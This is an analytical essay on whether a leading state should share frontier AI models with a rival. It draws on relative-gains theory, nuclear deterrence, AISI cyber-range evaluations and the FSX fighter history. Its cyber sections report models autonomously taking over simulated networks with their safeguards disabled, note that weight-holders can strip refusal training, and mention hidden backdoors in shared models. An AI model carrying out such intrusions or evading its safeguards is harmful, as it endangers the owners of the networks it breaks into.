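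Economists would call the added military danger an externality, an effect that the buyer and seller leave out of their bargain. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, argue that this, more than the prisoner's dilemma, explains why allies trade more freely with each other. Among allies the externality is a benefit, since one ally's strength helps to protect the others. But Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, surveyed earlier statistical work on whether allies trade more with each other and found the results inconsistent.

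The argument is stronger for goods that armies can use directly. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, a working paper on items such as semiconductors and drones, finds that the rules on these goods and trade in them both respond to changes in the security environment. From the policies it studies, it infers that the probability of winning a conflict is worth 2.5 times annual US GDP. If each percentage point is worth the same, a 10-point shift like the one in the example would be worth a quarter of annual US GDP, or more than seven trillion dollars, far more than any commercial gain from sharing a model. But the estimate depends on attributing the policies to security concerns, and governments also restrict trade to protect their own industries.

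Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, thought that earlier studies had made this mistake, confusing policies meant to make a country safer with policies meant to make it richer. He examined British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. If governments withheld gains from likely enemies, they should have done so in these cases, but he concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in either. He attributed this largely to there being several great powers, whose shifting alliances made it unlikely that a state could become safer by trading less with one of them. He also warned that economic conflict can make a threat worse. For example, the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan went to war that December partly to seize supplies in Southeast Asia.

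Even war seems to interrupt trade less than the theory suggests. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compares trade before, during and after wars for seven pairs of states since 1870 and finds no significant effect in most cases, though trade sometimes fell temporarily. With only seven pairs, the tests could have missed a real effect. But a state at war has strong reason to worry about its enemy's gains, so the result counts against the view that such gains usually stop trade.

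*Trade in War* suggests that a government at war considers how quickly the enemy could turn its gains from a product into military strength, and how much revenue a ban on the trade would lose. The government has a clear reason to ban a product only if the enemy could convert those gains quickly and the government can afford to lose the revenue. If conversion would take longer than the war, the enemy can't use the gains in the fighting.

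This history is consistent with Powell's argument. Ordinary trade may have changed the likely outcome of a war too little to make attacking more attractive, like the harmless small transfer in the example. British ministers may also have expected a war with Germany to be ruinous, or not expected one at all. The history is harder to reconcile with Gowa's argument that nearly all trade with an adversary adds to the danger, unless the addition is usually too small for governments to act on. An analyst applying the theory to AI would have to show that a frontier model shifts military strength much more than cotton or machine tools did.

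Trade might also make adversaries arm less. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) modelled two countries that fight over productive resources and found that trade reduces each one's incentive to arm, for any given level of arms on the other side. The effect works through the prices of what they sell each other. If they start with a similar mix of resources, they waste less on conflict and also get the usual benefits of trade. If their mixes are very different, trade can lead one of them to arm more. A gift of model weights creates no continuing exchange, so it would do little to discourage arming. Selling access over the internet might do more, because the supplier and the customer would both continue to have something to lose.

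### What nuclear weapons change

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, which in Powell's terms greatly raises the cost of war. Suppose the follower values the disputed prize at 100 and its main cities at 1,000. A 1 percent chance of losing those cities to nuclear retaliation then adds 10 to the expected cost of attacking, which is enough to cancel the whole advantage the transfer gave it. At a 10 percent chance, attacking would not be worthwhile even if the follower were certain to win the conventional war.

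Deterrence should therefore make Washington worry much less about Chinese gains than the balance of conventional forces alone would warrant. Sharing a model that helped China build better tanks would not give China more reason to invade the United States.

The Cold War only partly supports this. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through CoCom, a committee that lasted from 1949 to 1994. By the late 1960s Soviet missiles could certainly destroy American cities, but the restrictions stayed. But the United States also sold the Soviets huge quantities of grain in 1972, although by Gowa's reasoning grain also strengthens an adversary. Nuclear deterrence may have made American governments worry less about general economic gains, but not about gains in weapons.

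Nuclear powers still have some reason to worry about relative gains, because they do fight limited wars. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In a small war over a remote ridge or an island, each side may believe that the other won't risk its cities. The chance of nuclear retaliation could then be well below 1 percent, and a modest improvement in conventional strength could make an attack or a threat worthwhile. For the United States and China, the most important case is a war over Taiwan, but the stakes are so high that neither side could be confident of keeping it limited.

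### Whether AI could defeat deterrence

Deterrence works only if enough of a country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Governments protect them by moving missiles around on trucks and hiding submarines in the ocean. An AI system that could combine satellite images, radar and underwater recordings quickly enough might find them. Better AI could also help intercept any missiles that survived, or break into the networks a government uses to order a launch. A state that could do all this might expect to fight a nuclear power with bearable losses, and even a small lead in AI would then matter a great deal.

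The main argument against this is that a disarming attack has to work almost perfectly, because a single surviving missile might destroy a city. Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. It could never rehearse the whole attack against a real opponent.

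The defender can also respond by building more launchers and decoys, or by keeping its missiles ready to launch before the attacker's arrive, though that readiness makes an accidental war more likely. These measures are often cheaper than the sensors and interceptors needed to defeat them, which would take an attacker years to build even if an AI designed them quickly. The defender will also have its own AI, though perhaps a weaker model.

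Attacks on command networks are harder to dismiss. The calculation above treats each launcher as a separate problem, but a single flaw in the system that transmits launch orders could disable many of them at once, so an attacker might need to succeed only once. It would still have to trust that the flaw was real and that nobody had repaired it or arranged a backup, and it would risk losing its own cities if it was wrong. AI seems unlikely to make a government confident enough to try a disarming attack on a major nuclear power soon. But a government may still refuse to share AI with its rival if it sees even a small chance that the next few generations could make such an attack possible.

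That possibility also gives the follower a reason to be afraid. When war does little enough damage to make sharing dangerous, refusing to share can also be dangerous, because the follower may attack first. Suppose that in the worked example the leader shares nothing, and its growing lead will soon cut the follower's chance of winning from 30 to 10 percent. If each side loses 5 by fighting, the leader will then be able to demand 85 of the prize and leave the follower with 15. Fighting now is worth 25 to the follower, so if it cares mostly about the long run, it does better to attack before its position gets worse. The leader could promise not to use its advantage, but the follower couldn't hold it to that promise.

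## How far shared AI capability converts into military advantage

In the worked example of a war over territory, the leader's AI model raised the follower's chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent. Nobody has measured the real increase, and for some models it may be close to zero. Receiving a model does not immediately give an army more ships or trained pilots. The follower's gain depends on convertibility, meaning how readily it can turn better AI into military advantage, and on how long that takes.

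### From a file to a fighting force

A navy that received the weights of its rival's best model would first need inference compute to use it for finding enemy ships and assigning missiles to them. If 100,000 officers and analysts used the model at once and one eight-chip server could handle 100 of them (illustrative figures), the navy would need 8,000 chips. The largest commercial data centres have many times that number, so a chip shortage probably wouldn't keep a major power's armed forces from using the model in their offices. Running it continuously on every satellite image and drone video would take far more chips, so limits on chip exports could matter there. A frontier model is also too big to fit inside a small drone or missile, so these would have to receive its instructions by radio, which the enemy can jam.

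The navy then has to adapt the model to military data. Its original training covered a lot of public text and pictures but probably few sonar recordings or radar images of enemy warships. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, describes a December 2024 patent application in which a Chinese state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on satellite imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The idea is sensible, but persuading several secretive agencies to hand over their files in formats that one program can use may well take longer than the training. Peacetime data can also mislead, since an enemy fleet will behave differently in war.

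Engineers must next connect the model to sensors, weapons and command networks, many of them decades old and each with its own software and security rules. This is harder when the model comes from a rival, which could have trained it to fail on a secret signal. Nobody yet has a reliable way to search billions of weights for such a backdoor, so a sensible commander would hesitate to let the model choose targets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists hidden backdoors among the risks of building infrastructure jointly.

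Even a working model is of little use to officers who can't tell when to trust it. They may ignore a correct warning, or fire on a ferry that the model wrongly labels as a warship. Doctrine, the rules and habits by which a force fights, may also have to change. Producing a target list in two minutes instead of two hours makes no difference if an admiral still approves targets at a meeting every morning.

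The follower has limited time to benefit from a shared model, because its own developers are catching up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on hacking tasks as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar in other fields, a copy of the leader's weights would put China roughly half a year ahead of where it would be without a deal. A team that can use the model within two weeks would get nearly all of that head start, while a navy that needs two years to put it into service would get almost none, because China's own models would be better by then.

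### Cyber operations

Hackers can skip most of these steps because they already work on computers, their targets are software, and a small unit can change its habits quickly.

AISI measures what models can do for them with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over by itself. In *The Last Ones*, the attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish it. AISI later gave a newer version of the model the same test and a second one called *Cooling Tower*, as it explains in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

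In December AISI published results from *Zero Energy*, a better-protected network whose designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
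|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a thousand runs would cost less than $200,000, so a follower badly short of chips could still mount a great many attacks. Sharing inference compute along with the models would therefore make little difference here.

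AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to hack. The results therefore overstate the danger from ordinary customers, but the test setup is realistic for a state that holds the weights. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and the developer's filters run only on the developer's computers.

Other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be. No human or AI defenders were watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login credentials. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range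 of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but scored about the same on evasion (52 percent against 51), and a spy would need both skills to remain inside a defence ministry's network for a year.

Irregular's finding is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. Perhaps Irregular uses a stricter standard for "fully hardened". Most military networks presumably fall between AISI's simulated company and Irregular's toughest targets, but exactly where is secret.

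AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a six-month lead means tasks roughly 2.4 times as long (2 to the power of 6/4.7). A state six months behind could therefore use the leader's weights to automate attacks more than twice as long as its own best model could handle. The trend comes from self-contained exercises, so it is a poor guide to attacks on defended networks.

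The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to governments and has an interest in alarming them. But if the reports are right, China is already using AI in cyber operations without the United States sharing its own, so sharing would speed up a process that has already begun.

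A state that breaks into a rival's network may still gain little on the battlefield. Stolen plans are useful at once, but a cyberattack meant to help soldiers in the field has to hit the right system on the right day, and the defender can repair the damage. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Ukraine's army lost some of its communications but kept fighting.

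The leader's defenders can also use the model to find and repair flaws before the follower gets it. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A leader that shares its newest weights on release day gives up that time, while one that waits half a year keeps most of it.

### Conventional forces

Chinese military researchers have been able to use American AI models without any agreement between governments since 2023, when Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a very small amount. Meta's licence prohibited military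 use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it.

By 2025 Chinese military users had a good domestic alternative. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, and by March the PLA was using the company's models in a range of non-combat roles, according to a *South China Morning Post* report summarised in FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Two months is fast for any army, but translating documents and answering staff questions requires no connection to weapons and little change in doctrine.

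*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for AI that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, covering command, surveillance, targeting and related tasks. A later article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick), describes requests that name particular models. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States restricts. It planned to use them with DeepSeek and Alibaba models to study how objects appear to infrared and other sensors.

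A request for a system doesn't show that the PLA has it, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents don't allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters reviewed similar tenders and patents and could not establish whether all the products existed. An army is least likely to advertise publicly for its most capable systems, so the tenders could understate the PLA's progress as easily as overstate it.

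Records of awarded contracts give a slightly better idea of how the PLA buys AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's CSET, counts 2,857 AI-related awards in 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of these organisations won more than one. State-owned firms and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA won the most. The awards look more like many separate experiments than the construction of one large system, and the successful ones will eventually have to work together.

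The PLA seems to have plenty of models, and its shortages seem to lie elsewhere. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems pose serious national security challenges for the United States. An American model would be several months better than the good model the PLA already has, but it would help at the stage of the process where the PLA has the least difficulty.

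The United States has not found it easy to turn AI capability into military advantage either, even though it has had the best models first. In The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, CSET researchers describe American military procurement as moving at a "glacial pace" and argue that the Pentagon needs engineers from the AI companies working inside it, not merely licences for their models. Washington had also classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, effectively cutting the government off from one of the leading developers.

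### AI research and gains that accumulate

A follower could also use the shared model to help build its own next model. The shared model could write code, run experiments and help interpret the results. The follower could also train its own model on the shared model's answers, a technique called distillation.

American laboratories claim large effects from using AI in their own AI research and development. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher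 a few days.

All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 percent. The figures also measure who does the work rather than how fast the research goes. If a project spends 40 percent of its time on coding and 60 percent waiting for experiments to run, an AI that halves the coding time makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. Even an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make it only about 1.67 times as fast, because the experiments would still take as long. A follower with fewer chips waits longer for its experiments, so the same model would speed up its research less than the leader's.

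Even a modest acceleration would be important if it compounded. In *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (*International Security*, 1996), the political scientist John Matthews argued that relative gains in general matter most when they accumulate, meaning that an advantage in one round makes it easier to gain in the next. A small loss now can then grow into a large one because the state starts each round further behind, whereas it could make up the loss later if every round started afresh.

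Territory is a familiar case. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that bargain over land in successive periods, where the division in one period determines each state's chances of winning a war in the next. A state that concedes land therefore also weakens its position in later negotiations.

A small calculation shows when AI research would behave like this. Suppose the follower trails by six months, and the leader's weights let the follower's researchers work 20 percent faster until its own models match the shared one. In those six months the follower makes 1.2 months of extra progress, so its own models then trail by 4.8 months. If nothing further happens, the gap stays there. But the extra progress also gives the follower better AI for its next round of research. If each gain produces another half its size in the following half-year,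 the follower adds 0.6 months, then 0.3 and so on, for a total gain of 2.4 months, and the gap settles at 3.6. If each gain produces another just as large, the follower adds 1.2 months every half-year and catches up completely in two and a half years.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, but the feedback should also help a leader that shares nothing, because its better AI should speed up its research and widen its lead. If the feedback were already strong, the gap would probably have grown as the laboratories automated their work. On AISI's cyber tests, the gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. This is only weak evidence against strong feedback so far, because distillation may have helped the Chinese developers keep up, and the closed models they matched came out before the jump in ability that AISI saw in April 2026.

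AI research therefore looks like a case of the kind Matthews had in mind, though probably a mild one. Even a mild case would matter to military planners, because the benefit of a gift would no longer expire before a slow-moving navy could use it. If the follower's own models are permanently a month or two ahead of where they would otherwise have been, its forces benefit whenever they get a model into service.

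### Why conversion may be slow

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the military organisation has to change. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but its navy continued to see carriers mainly as support for battleships. By 1941 the American and Japanese navies, which had experimented more boldly, were well ahead.

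Under Horowitz's theory, how easily a military can adopt AI depends on the use. A copied model costs little, so money is an obstacle mainly to acquiring chips and weapons. Changing the organisation is harder, especially for old services with settled ideas about their purpose. To reorganise around machine-generated target lists, a missile force has to take authority away from people who spent decades earning it, while a hacking unit can simply add a tool. The theory is therefore consistent with shared AI producing an advantage quickly in cyber operations and slowly in conventional forces.

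Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can improve almost every activity, as electricity did. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. The spread takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers with the right training. In earlier work with Allan Dafoe, he used the example of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed military effects, which come partly through a more productive civilian economy.

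If Ding is right, a follower that receives the leader's best model will not soon gain a great military advantage, and its supply of competent engineers matters more than six months of access. He has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would slow conversion there. Sharing could still be harmful, because the gains that come through the civilian economy are the kind that worried Gowa, and over twenty years they could exceed anything hackers achieve.

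AI might spread faster than electricity did, since it needs no new wires or motors in every factory. CNAS reports that Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users in China during the 2026 Spring Festival holiday. In March an open-source program that lets models carry out everyday tasks became a craze there, and every major Chinese technology company had its own version within days. Military adoption could be slower, because armed forces have to connect AI to weapons and get senior officers' approval.

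A better objection to Horowitz and Ding is that a sufficiently capable model could do much of the conversion itself. It could label the sonar recordings and write the software that joins an old radar to a new command system, work that now takes engineers years. This would greatly shorten the two middle steps, but it would do less to speed up training officers, testing weapons at sea or persuading the people who control secret data to share it. Past technologies couldn't help with their own adoption in this way, so AI may take less time than they did. However, nobody has yet shown an army using AI to turn AI into military advantage quickly.

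### Which kinds of sharing convert fastest

The newest weights convert into military advantage fastest, because a cyber unit could use them within days or weeks of receiving them. Most of this advantage disappears once the follower has a similar model of its own. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra in cyber capability to appear during 2027. After that, an old copy of Astra's weights would give a hostile government little that it couldn't download.

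Training methods would not help the follower's cyber units immediately, but their benefits could accumulate, because each model the follower builds with those methods can help build the next. A joint laboratory might provide both immediate and cumulative gains, which makes it the riskiest kind of sharing for a leader that fears its rival's military strength.

Access to a model over the internet could help hackers as quickly as a copy of its weights would, but the supplier can keep its filters running and watch for attacks. Such access is of little use for conventional military purposes, because a follower would be reluctant to send military secrets to its rival's computers or to build weapons that depend on those computers.

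Some research on making AI safe also has military use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make models safer, but it also made them much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verifying what AI systems do, and on shared protocols, may be better suited to cooperation between rivals.

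To get the benefits of sharing with the least military risk, the leading state could therefore withhold its training methods and release a model to its rival about six months late, after its own defenders have used the model to repair their systems.

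## The FSX fighter dispute between the United States and Japan

A leader that releases an older model but keeps its training methods gives its rival part of what it knows. The United States tried something similar with a fighter aircraft in the late 1980s. It agreed to share the design of its F-16 with Japan for a new fighter, the FSX (Fighter Support-Experimental), then spent much of 1989 arguing about whether it was giving away too much. Political scientists have often used the dispute to test whether relative gains matter even between allies.

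### From a Japanese fighter to a joint one

Japanese companies had built American military aircraft under licence since the 1950s. By the early 1980s Japan needed to replace the F-1, a Japanese-designed fighter that was already obsolete when it went into production, according to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024). In 1985 the government decided to develop the replacement at home. Its trade and industry ministry hoped that Japanese engineers would learn systems integration, the work of making an aircraft's parts function together, and later use that skill on airliners. The finance and foreign ministries warned that developing the fighter alone would offend Washington.

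The Pentagon began trying to stop the FSX project that summer. Lorell (1995), in *Troubled Partnership*, a history written at the RAND research institute for the US Air Force, explains that American officials wanted the two countries to use compatible weapons and Japan to spend its defence money efficiently. They also wanted to prevent Japan from acquiring an independent arms industry, which might lead to a more independent security policy. American fighter manufacturers had also complained because they feared a new competitor.

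The Pentagon wanted Japan to buy a finished American aircraft but never thought this very likely, so it proposed that the two countries modify one together. Japan gave in during 1987, a year of bitter trade disputes in which Americans also learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. In October Japan chose General Dynamics' F-16 as the aircraft to modify.

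The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 29 November 1988. Japan would pay for all the development, then expected to cost about $1.2 billion, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would lead it. American companies would get 40 percent of the budget, or roughly $480 million. The United States would also receive, free of charge, any technology Japan derived from F-16 data, and it could buy what Japan had invented separately. Americans called this return of technology "flowback".

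### What Japan stood to gain

Many in Congress saw the agreement as a giveaway to the United States' toughest economic competitor. Japanese companies had already taken much of the American market for cars and consumer electronics, and critics expected them to use F-16 technology to build airliners that would compete with Boeing's. Senator John Heinz called the deal a "fire sale" and wrote that Japan would pay $500 million for know-how that had cost General Dynamics more than $7 billion.

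Heinz was complaining partly about the price, which a seller can do without caring about its rank. The fear that Japan would catch up in aircraft is closer to a concern about relative gains. But the Pentagon could use the same concern to defend the agreement, because it had a different alternative in mind. Critics compared the agreement with Japan buying finished F-16s, from which Japanese engineers would have learned little, while the Pentagon compared it with Japan designing a fighter alone, from which they would have learned more.

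The Pentagon's comparison looks sounder. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the programme several times. In GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997), American officials and industry experts judged that Japan was gaining experience and capability, but less than it would have from developing its own fighter. But Japan might not have built one if Washington had refused to share. Lorell thought the United States could have pushed harder for Japan to build an American aircraft under licence, at some risk that Japan would go ahead alone.

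### The 1989 review and the votes in Congress

The Pentagon had largely kept the Department of Commerce out of the negotiations. A law that took effect in October 1988 required the Pentagon to consider how such agreements would affect American industry and to seek Commerce's advice. Conahan (1989), a senior GAO official, told Congress in May 1989 that Commerce had received only a cursory briefing in late October 1988, when the talks were virtually complete (*U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment Program*).

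The critics got another chance when George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989. In February he ordered an interagency review, and his commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, got his department included by threatening to conduct its own study. Washington then reopened the agreement. On 28 April Japan accepted "clarifications" that promised American companies about 40 percent of the production work as well as the development work, tightened the safeguards on American technology and confirmed American access to Japanese technology.

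In Snidal's formula, the larger work share and the access raised the American gain, V, and the safeguards lowered Japan's gain, W. Both changes raised V/W, so they could have persuaded a government that weighted relative gains slightly too heavily to accept the original deal. A government indifferent to Japan's gain would also have welcomed the extra work and access, but it would have had less reason to want the safeguards unless it expected Japan to use the technology to take American sales.

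On 16 May the Senate voted 52 to 47 against blocking the agreement. It then voted 72 to 27 for a resolution from Senator Robert Byrd that would have required American companies to get at least 40 percent of the value of any production and the government to withhold critical engine technology. The House agreed in June. Bush vetoed the resolution at the end of July, and in September the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed.

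Even then work could not start, because the two companies had deadlocked in August over who could use the Japanese technology and who would pay for it, and the Air Force had stopped sending F-16 data. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) records that the governments settled this in February 1990 and that the first American engineers went to Japan in March.

### Mastanduno's three cases

In the 1991 *International Security* article *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared the FSX dispute with two other American disputes with Japan, over satellites and high-definition television. In each, the Japanese government was helping its companies enter an advanced industry. Mastanduno found that American officials worried about relative gains in all three cases, but that the worry shaped policy only on the fighter and satellites.

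Japanese government agencies had been buying Japanese satellites to give domestic manufacturers experience. In 1989 the United States named this an unfair practice under a trade law that exposed Japan to retaliation, and the next year Japan agreed to open most of these purchases to foreign bidders. American companies wanted the sales, so the outcome doesn't prove that Washington cared about its rank relative to Japan. But governments buy few satellites, so the sales alone seem a small reason for the confrontation.

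High-definition television caused at least as much alarm. American electronics companies argued that whoever made the new televisions would also dominate the market for the chips and screens inside them. Crane, who favoured government action, compared the links between these industries to a food chain. In 1989 a trade association asked for about $1.35 billion in loans, guarantees and grants, and the Bush administration refused.

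Mastanduno traced the difference largely to what each response required of the government. In the fighter case, the government was already a party to the agreement and could change the terms, and for satellites it could use an existing trade law. Helping the television makers would have meant subsidising an industry, which Bush's economic advisers opposed on principle. Officials who are very concerned about a rival's gain can therefore still do nothing if the remedy is expensive or conflicts with their other beliefs. Refusing to share an AI model is an easy remedy by this standard, since it requires no subsidy.

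The three disputes Mastanduno chose are well known and not typical of American dealings with Japan. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* notes that between January 1976 and June 1980 alone, Washington authorised 100 agreements for American and Japanese companies to make aircraft or their parts together, and few people outside the industry noticed. Mastanduno attributed the change to the United States losing ground economically while the Soviet threat was fading. *When Collaboration Works*, a later study of joint arms projects, fits this view, as it argues that a shared threat gives governments a reason to overcome opposition at home.

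### Spar's explanation from domestic interests

Mastanduno wrote mostly about the United States as a single actor protecting its position. The political scientist Debora Spar instead examined politics inside the governments in *Co-developing the FSX Fighter: The Domestic Calculus of International Co-operation* (1992). She argued that the terms of the deal depended on how agencies, companies and legislators expected it to affect them.

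The positions agencies took in Washington support Spar's explanation. The Defense and State Departments, which managed the alliance, and the National Security Council defended the agreement. Commerce led the opposition, joined by officials from the Labor and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office. Commerce had asked to take charge of reviewing such deals as early as 1981, during an argument over the F-15 fighter, so it had an interest in winning whether or not Japan ever built an airliner. The timing also supports Spar. Between the signing in November 1988 and the review in February 1989, a new president took office and Commerce gained a say in the decision, but Japan did not become a more dangerous competitor.

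Domestic interests explain less well why Commerce won in 1989 after failing in the early 1980s. GAO had warned in 1982 that the F-15 agreement was helping Japan develop a civil aircraft industry, and Commerce had made much the same case, but the Pentagon dismissed the idea of a formal review. By 1989 Japan's companies had become much stronger, which fits Mastanduno's argument. Simple lobbying doesn't explain the revolt either, since General Dynamics stood to profit from the agreement and the main opponents were officials and members of Congress. Growing worry about Japan's position probably made the opposition possible, and the rivalry between departments determined when it succeeded and what it demanded.

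### What technology moved each way

Washington's safeguards were strictest for software. The F-16 is deliberately unstable so that it can turn quickly, and a computer has to adjust its control surfaces constantly to keep it in the air. The source code, the version of a program that engineers can read and change, would have shown the Japanese how this worked. GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, from February 1990, reports that the U.S. government would release some source code for the aircraft's other electronics but none for its digital flight controls.

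The Air Force reviewed about 10,560 technical documents on the F-16 and found roughly 95 percent releasable in some form. It approved only data that "would not compromise national security or provide Japan with a technology advantage". The second condition is close to a written rule about relative gains. When Mitsubishi asked again for 250 documents it had not received, the Air Force released 25, released 26 more with changes and refused most of the rest. General Dynamics engineers had to teach their Japanese colleagues without mentioning anything on the forbidden list, which frustrated both sides.

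| Technology | Terms | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 design data | To Japan, mostly released | Became the basis of the new fighter |
| Flight-control source code | Withheld from Japan | Japan wrote its own |
| Engine | Japanese firm to build an average of 60 percent under licence, without the critical technology | Little new capability for Japan |
| Composite wing | To the United States, free | Too costly to produce, but some tooling methods proved useful |
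| Radar | To the United States, for payment | Air Force tested five modules; also judged too costly |

Japan had some trouble because the United States withheld the source code. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) found that American officials considered the flight-control software the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight, which took place that October, about two years later than once planned. But Japan solved the problem. In December 1993, while the software was still unfinished, Japan had asked the United States to classify it as Japan's own invention, and in 1994 the United States agreed. American companies that wanted the software would therefore have to negotiate a licence for it.

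Lorell thought the restrictions on F-16 data had helped to produce a largely Japanese design, which the Pentagon had been trying to avoid. The Pentagon wanted to hand over the data so that Japan would have less to design, while Congress and the Commerce Department wanted to hold it back. Each refusal gave Japanese engineers a reason to design something themselves. By 1995 the aircraft was, in his judgement, a virtually all-new Japanese fighter broadly based on the F-16. Another cause was that Japan's military engineers had never wanted a joint project and took every opportunity to modify the design, including making the wing 25 percent larger and the fuselage longer.

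The flowback of Japanese technology disappointed the Americans who had fought for it. Japan planned to make the wing's internal structure and lower skin as a single piece, bonding carbon-fibre parts together in an oven instead of fastening them. It hoped this wing would be about 25 percent lighter than a metal one. American engineers had tried the method on small structures in the 1970s and rejected it for large ones as too risky and expensive. The radar used about 2,000 small modules, and the Pentagon hoped Japan had found a cheap way to make them, but on inspection Japan's manufacturing methods were much like those of American industry. By 1997 the clearest American benefit was that Lockheed, which had taken over the F-16 business, was using tooling techniques from the wing in the programme that led to the F-35 fighter.

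The United States gained more in money. Its companies received about $1.2 billion in development work. In July 1996 the two governments agreed to produce 130 of the aircraft, by then renamed the F-2, with an expected American share of $4.1 billion. These figures are sales, not profits. Japan stopped at 94 production aircraft, the last delivered in 2011.

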